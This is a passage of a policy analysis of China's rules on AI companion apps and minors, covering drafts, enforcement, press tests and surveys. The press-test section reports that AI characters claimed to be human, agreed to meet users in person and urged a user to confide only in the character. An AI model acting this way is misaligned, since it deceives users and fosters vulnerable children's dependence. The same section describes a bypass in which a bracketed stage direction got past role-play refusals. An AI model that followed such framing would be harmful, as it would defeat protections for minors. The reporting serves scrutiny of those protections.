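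They would also limit the rules to services whose main function or characteristic is to build or maintain an emotional relationship. This would give developers of general assistants more certainty, but it would make it easier for a company to argue that its chatbot is mainly a work tool, even if many teenagers confide in it.

The final text also doesn't define "provider", so it is unclear who must comply. The December draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to offer human-like interaction services. Dong and Wang want separate duties for companies that run companion apps and companies that supply the underlying models, since a supplier may not know how its customers use a model. The question matters in practice for Article 11, on training data, because an app developer may have had no part in training the model.

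Dong and Wang's more fundamental criticism is that the Companion Measures give special protection to minors and older people but treat all other users alike, regardless of mental health or intellectual disability. Under the Civil Code, by contrast, legal capacity depends on both age and mental condition. Dong and Wang recommend a risk assessment before a user opens highly immersive functions, repeated if the user's behaviour later changes.

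Age alone is a crude measure of vulnerability. A severely depressed nineteen-year-old may be at greater risk than a contented seventeen-year-old, though the crisis duties in Article 13 protect both. But age is much easier to check than mental health. Dong and Wang acknowledge that companies could misuse sensitive mental health data, and they propose human review and limits on how the results are used. Even so, their system would have companion apps collect psychological information from many people who need no special protection.

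### The draft State Council provisions

The 25 articles of *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定（征求意见稿）* (CAC, 2026) cover online services for minors in general, not just companion apps, as well as devices and app stores. Article 4 repeats the ban on virtual relatives, partners and similar relationships for everyone under 18. It also bans services that induce addiction or may seriously affect minors' physical or mental health.

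The most important change for general chatbots is in Article 5, which would let providers offer "AI services that may affect minors' cognition" (可能影响未成年人认知的人工智能服务) to under-16s only through minor mode. In the CCTV report, Yuan Ningning of China University of Political Science and Law explains that platforms already had to build such a mode, but parents and children mostly decided whether to use it. Under the draft, the platform would have to switch users to minor mode once it identified them as minors. For those aged 16 and 17, Article 24 only encourages its use.

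The draft does not define "affect cognition". The phrase could most obviously cover a homework helper and, read broadly, almost any chatbot that answers questions. Article 5 could therefore apply to some services that the Companion Measures exclude. But Article 11 describes minor mode in terms of harmful content, personal data, internet addiction and parental supervision. It doesn't require a homework app to withhold answers, so a pupil could still rely on the app for all the thinking in an approved minor mode.

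Article 6 would require providers to be able to identify minors. They should lawfully combine methods such as identity documents, the national online identity service, one-time face checks that store no image, and analysis of behaviour. A provider that avoided learning its users' ages would risk a penalty for that alone.

Article 8 would ban algorithmic models that induce emotional dependence, addiction or excessive spending in minors. It would apply to recommendation systems as well as chatbots, and to the design of a service even when no particular reply is harmful.

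Article 18 would set essentially the same penalties as the Minors Online Regulations, with company fines normally between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. These penalties would cover violations of the bans in Article 4, the minor mode requirement in Article 5 and the duty to identify minors. Article 18 does not list the algorithm ban in Article 8, so violations of that ban would fall under Article 21, which refers to the penalties in other laws. The authorities could perhaps still apply Article 18 by treating an addictive algorithm as part of a service that induces addiction, which Article 4 bans.

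Comments closed on 17 October 2026, and the State Council does not appear to have adopted the provisions by early December. The draft says it will take effect in 2026 but leaves the month and day blank, apparently in expectation of quick adoption.

If the State Council adopts the draft as an administrative regulation, it will prevail under China's Legislation Law wherever it conflicts with the Interim Measures or the Companion Measures, which are lower-ranking departmental rules issued by the CAC with other bodies. Article 10 would remain in force, but the authorities could not use its general wording to excuse a provider from the regulation's stricter duties.

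The higher rank also explains the larger fines. A 2021 State Council notice generally caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm life or health. The Companion Measures set their maximum fines at these amounts. The caps do not apply to the State Council's own regulations. The Interim Measures and the Companion Measures both defer to penalties in administrative regulations, so the larger fines would apply without amending either.

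## What products, enforcement and surveys show

The Companion Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Chinese newspapers tested AI companion apps the day before, the day after and about a month later. Most of the apps had a minor mode, but in most of those a child could avoid it with a tap.

### Minor modes in companion apps

The earliest test, Zhang Wenjia's *AI拟人化新规前夜* (*Southern Metropolis Daily*, 2026), covered ten apps, including ByteDance's Maoxiang, MiniMax's Xingye and the role-play app Zhumengdao (筑梦岛). All ten had a minor mode, but only two had any way of checking a user's age. Talkmaker asked new users whether they were 18 and required a name and identity number from anyone who said yes. Zhumengdao asked for identification after the reporter typed "I am a 12-year-old student" in a chat. Most of the others showed a pop-up recommending minor mode, then let users continue with only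 a phone number. One, Pengpeng, didn't require an account.

Minor mode did not reliably prevent the relationships that the Companion Measures were about to ban. PinkTalk still offered 11 characters that a user could start a romance with, including a male university student. A Maoxiang character agreed to act as the user's father and asked the user to confide only in him. Several apps refused to play a boyfriend at first, but did so after the reporter added a bracketed stage direction saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The filters seem to have checked each message separately without tracking how the conversation developed. No app later ended the story on the grounds that the user had said they were a minor.

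When the reporter expressed extreme emotions, only one of the ten apps, Zhumengdao, displayed a crisis hotline. The other nine just offered simple comfort. Some characters also kept pretending to be human and agreed to meet the user in person.

Two days later, *Beijing Daily*'s *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026) described much tighter minor modes. Maoxiang still displayed a few educational characters but blocked every attempt to talk to them. Xingye asked for a guardian's name, identity number and phone number, and shut minors out between 10 pm and 6 am. Zhumengdao allowed 40 minutes a day, with a reminder to rest every 15 minutes, and capped spending at 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan a month. Its daily limit is stricter than the one hour that the CAC's guidelines recommend for a younger teenager's total phone use.

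Maoxiang went from offering a character willing to act as a virtual father to allowing no conversation at all. The change came so close to the deadline that the new rules are the most likely explanation. Zhumengdao's case is less clear, because one of the few characters it left open to children aged 9 to 15 was a "compliment simulator" that had agreed to be the reporter's boyfriend in Zhang's test.

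These restrictions only affect children whom the app treats as minors. *Beijing Daily* found that new users could start using Zhumengdao, Maoxiang or Xingye without an identity check. When the reporter claimed to be 13, Maoxiang showed a warning, but users could close it and keep chatting. MoMood, however, required a name, an identity number and an emergency contact from anyone who claimed to be an adult, and EVE accepted only adults, with the same kind of real-name check.

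But identity numbers are easy to borrow. In *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), by Shell Finance, the *Beijing News*' business desk, a ninth-grader identified as Zhou Qi said she ran three adult accounts and one minor account on a companion app. She had used the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. Her parents did not know. She chatted for two or three hours on school days and at least five during the holidays.

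Shell Finance also tested eight apps in August. In six of them, a user could dismiss the minor-mode pop-up by tapping "I understand". The other two required an identity number for adult mode but no face scan, so Zhou's method would have worked on them. In one app's minor mode, a character still called the reporter "husband", and three paid features appeared within 11 exchanges.

A reporter who gets past a barrier shows that it can fail, but not how many children get past it. No provider in these articles says how many minors it has identified or how many of them moved to an adult account. The August article doesn't name its eight apps, so a comparison with July would not show whether the market had improved. The tests covered companion apps, so they are poor evidence of how a general assistant such as DeepSeek treats a pupil who asks for help with an essay.

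### The withdrawal of AI agents

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed "agents" from Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's best-known general assistants. Agents were customised chatbots that users could create or talk to, each with its own personality, instructions and conversation history. They included virtual lovers, imitations of dead people and characters of the user's own design, according to Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026).

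Yuanbao removed its agents on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen announced on 4 July that theirs would close on 15 July, the day the Companion Measures took effect, as Lin Wenqi (2026) reported in *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能*. Doubao said it was closing its agents because it was adjusting product functions. In a separate notice, quoted in *National Business Daily*'s *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026), Qwen cited "upgrade and maintenance" and gave an earlier date, 10 July, for human-like and user-built agents.

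Neither explanation mentions the new rules or children, but three competitors are very unlikely to have dropped the same feature within about two weeks for unrelated technical reasons. The Companion Measures gave them a good reason to drop it, because companion functions can bring a general assistant under the new duties. Article 10 of the Interim Measures had already applied to the same assistants for almost three years.

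The withdrawal was both too broad and too narrow to count as a measure for minors. It removed agents for adults as well, including work tools that involved no emotional interaction. Lin asked whether the tools would return, but Qwen and Yuanbao had not answered by the time of publication. Doubao's notice directed users who wanted new agents to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Teenagers attached to a Doubao character were thus referred to a companion app whose adult mode did not require an identity check at sign-up.

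### Enforcement in Shanghai

The best-known action against a companion app came a year earlier. On 19 June 2025, the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, which MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025) calls Dreamland AI. The regulator was concerned about vulgar and inappropriate content and ordered the company to correct its moderation failures immediately and strengthen its oversight.

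A summons of this kind (约谈) is a meeting at which officials tell a company what to fix, and it is not itself a fine or a suspension. The reported failings concerned what the characters said. Article 10 addresses minors' dependence on a service, which can develop even when the characters say nothing inappropriate.

In Zhang's July 2026 test, Zhumengdao was one of only two apps that checked users' ages and the only one that offered a crisis hotline. The summons may have prompted its operator to add these features, but the operator could also have added them to prepare for the Companion Measures. The app still failed the test on virtual partners.

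Shanghai has also run wider campaigns. The regulator's 2025 campaign against AI misuse targeted six kinds of violation, including "undressing" tools, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. Platforms removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents and penalised over 1,400 accounts, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). By 26 June 2026, the first stage of another campaign had removed more than 14,000 agents. *National Business Daily* gives undressing tools and gambling as examples from MiniMax's platform.

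The large totals count illegal content and unregistered products, so they don't measure whether children's dependence has fallen. In none of these cases did a regulator penalise a provider under Article 10's clause on minors. The closest action came in 2026, when the Shanghai office briefed almost a hundred platforms to prepare them for the Companion Measures, a newer and more specific rule, and pressed them to check minors' identities and guard against emotional dependence.

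The pattern is understandable from an official's point of view, because an inspector can immediately recognize an undressing tool as illegal, while dependence develops over weeks in private conversations and Article 10 sets no threshold for it. These cases are consistent with Singer and Sheehan's complaint that nobody had followed up the 2023 clause, although a handful of press reports from one city can't rule out unpublished warnings elsewhere.

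### What pupils told researchers

China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, and 26.4% of them were 19 or younger, according to official figures in the *People's Daily* article *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (2026). That is roughly 159 million people, including adults aged 18 and 19.

The most widely quoted evidence on how pupils use AI is a survey of 8,563 primary and secondary pupils by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Sun Hongyan (2026), who led the survey, describes it in *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力*. Between June and August 2025, her team used multi-stage random sampling to survey pupils in urban and rural areas of Beijing, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Henan, Sichuan, Shaanxi and Liaoning. The sample is large and fairly broad, but it covers only seven regions of the country.

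Overall, 61.7% of the pupils had used generative AI, with rates of 60.0% in primary school and 56.1% in junior secondary school. *People's Daily* points out that national guidelines from 2025 forbid primary pupils to use open-ended generation on their own. However, the published figure doesn't distinguish children who used AI alone from those who used it with a parent.

Sun reports that 21.5% of the minors "want to chat with AI and don't want to chat with real people" (想与AI聊天，不想与真人聊天). News reports often say that more than 20% "only" want to chat with AI, though CCTV News' *“AI带娃”靠谱吗* (2025) describes this as a tendency. Sun's article doesn't give the answer options, so the figure may combine children who agreed strongly with others who agreed a little.

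It is also unclear whether the 21.5% refers to all pupils or only to those who had used AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents it as a share of everyone surveyed. But *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou Shuo, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents used AI to complete homework. Since only 61.7% of respondents had ever used AI, the 71% must refer to AI users. *People's Daily* also explicitly limits another result, on confiding in AI, to users. If the survey put this whole set of questions only to users, the pupils who would rather talk to AI make up about 13% of the sample.

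The table shows the answers closest to the two harms in Article 10 and the share of all pupils each would represent on that assumption.

| Answer | Published share | Share of all pupils, if only AI users answered |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to rely on AI and not think for themselves | 20.5% | 12.6% |
| Has AI write their homework | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Wants to chat with AI and not with real people | 21.5% | 13.3% |
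| Wants to ask only AI when something is troubling them | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Feels anxious because of using AI too much | 21.0% | 13.0% |

Even the lower figures would mean millions of children nationwide, but they do not measure addiction. A child can tick "don't want to chat with real people" after a quarrel with a friend. While 46.4% said they would turn only to AI with their troubles, only 35.2% said they used AI to chat or share their feelings, so some pupils were apparently describing a preference or a mood rather than a habit.

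A clinical diagnosis would need firmer evidence. According to Zhao Zikun's *游戏之后，我们要开始担心孩子对AI上瘾吗？* (2026), the psychiatrist Zheng Yi regards dependence on AI as a psychological dependence related to gaming addiction, not a separate illness. Xu Gaoyang, a therapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, told *People's Daily* that in recent years noticeably more of the adolescents seen there rely too much on chatting with AI. Such observations show that serious cases exist, but adolescents at a psychiatric hospital are hardly typical of young people in general.

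#### Unhappy children and AI

The differences between groups of pupils are larger than most of the headline results. Pupils under great psychological stress were 29.6 percentage points more likely than those under little stress to prefer AI to people. For pupils with a very bad relationship with their parents, the gap was 25.1 points. School seems to matter as well. In *当AI偷走孩子的心，家校如何补位*, Li Ruixuan (2026) reports that 51.2% of pupils on bad terms with their teachers wanted to chat only with AI, nearly 30 points more than among pupils on good terms.

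Sun says that stress and family relationships influence AI use, and that good relationships protect children. That may well be right, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish it. A lonely child may turn to a chatbot, long evenings with a chatbot may make a child lonelier, or bullying may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

The figures on parenting have the same problem. Among children whose parents firmly opposed AI, 36.6% wanted to rely on it and avoid thinking, compared with 19.5% of those whose parents supported its use and discussed it with them. Sun concludes that bans carry higher and more hidden risks, but parents often ban something because their child already overuses it. A study that followed the same families over time could test whether the opposition or the reliance came first.

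Parents are not a reliable basis for the protections in the technical standards. Li reports that 67.9% of families had no rules for using AI. A second survey, by the China National Academy of Educational Sciences in the summer of 2025, suggests that many parents don't know their children use it. The survey covered more than 320,000 pupils, 280,000 parents and 50,000 teachers in 31 provinces, according to *People's Daily*. It found that 85.6% of pupils had used AI to complete homework, but only 17.8% of parents and 13.8% of teachers thought pupils commonly used AI.

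The 85.6% figure is almost twice the rate in Sun's survey, where 71% of users equals about 44% of all pupils. The second survey asked about AI in general, which could include older homework apps, and *People's Daily* quotes its figure alongside one for central and western China. Because the surveys asked different questions, the safest estimate is that between four and nine pupils in ten have used AI for homework.

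Neither survey can show whether Article 10 works, because both took place about two years after it came into force and there is no equivalent measurement from before. Both also predate the Companion Measures, so they can serve as a baseline for judging the new rules if researchers repeat the same questions.

### Did the gaming limits work?

Video games offer the closest real test of time limits, because China's 2019 rules restricted minors' play by law. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared play before and after those rules, using anonymised records from Unity, a US company whose software runs many games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion Chinese profiles, as Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, and ran from August 2019 to January 2020.

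Zendle and colleagues counted how often accounts played heavily, which PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working* defines as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. After the limits took effect, accounts were 1.14 times more likely to play heavily in a given week (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). The researchers did not treat this rise as meaningful because they had decided before the analysis that only a doubling would matter in practice. The result held when they also examined the stricter limits of 2021.

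With so many records, chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The main weakness is that the result covers all accounts, not just minors'. Adults could play as long as they liked, and if they made up most of the heavy players, the total could hide even a sharp fall among teenagers. There are also more profiles than people in China, so one player must often have had several, and someone who split five hours between two profiles might not count as heavy on either.

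The statistics on heavy play also miss some of the reductions the government wanted, because they count only play above a threshold. A fourteen-year-old who cut back from three hours a day to the permitted hour and a half, for example, would never have appeared in them.

In contrast, a later study by Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, reports that young people largely complied with the 2021 limits and played less, and that the change extended beyond heavy gamers. Both results can be true, since the earlier one concerns extreme play across all accounts and the later one concerns the age group that the rules targeted. But the limits applied to minors nationwide at once, leaving no comparable group of Chinese children outside them, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes at the time.

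The more hopeful result applies only partly to chatbots. The gaming limits relied on a fixed allowance and an identity system that chatbot providers cannot use, whereas the Companion Measures let providers decide how long any limit in minor mode is. A child who reaches Zhumengdao's 40-minute limit can continue the same conversation in another companion app or a general assistant.
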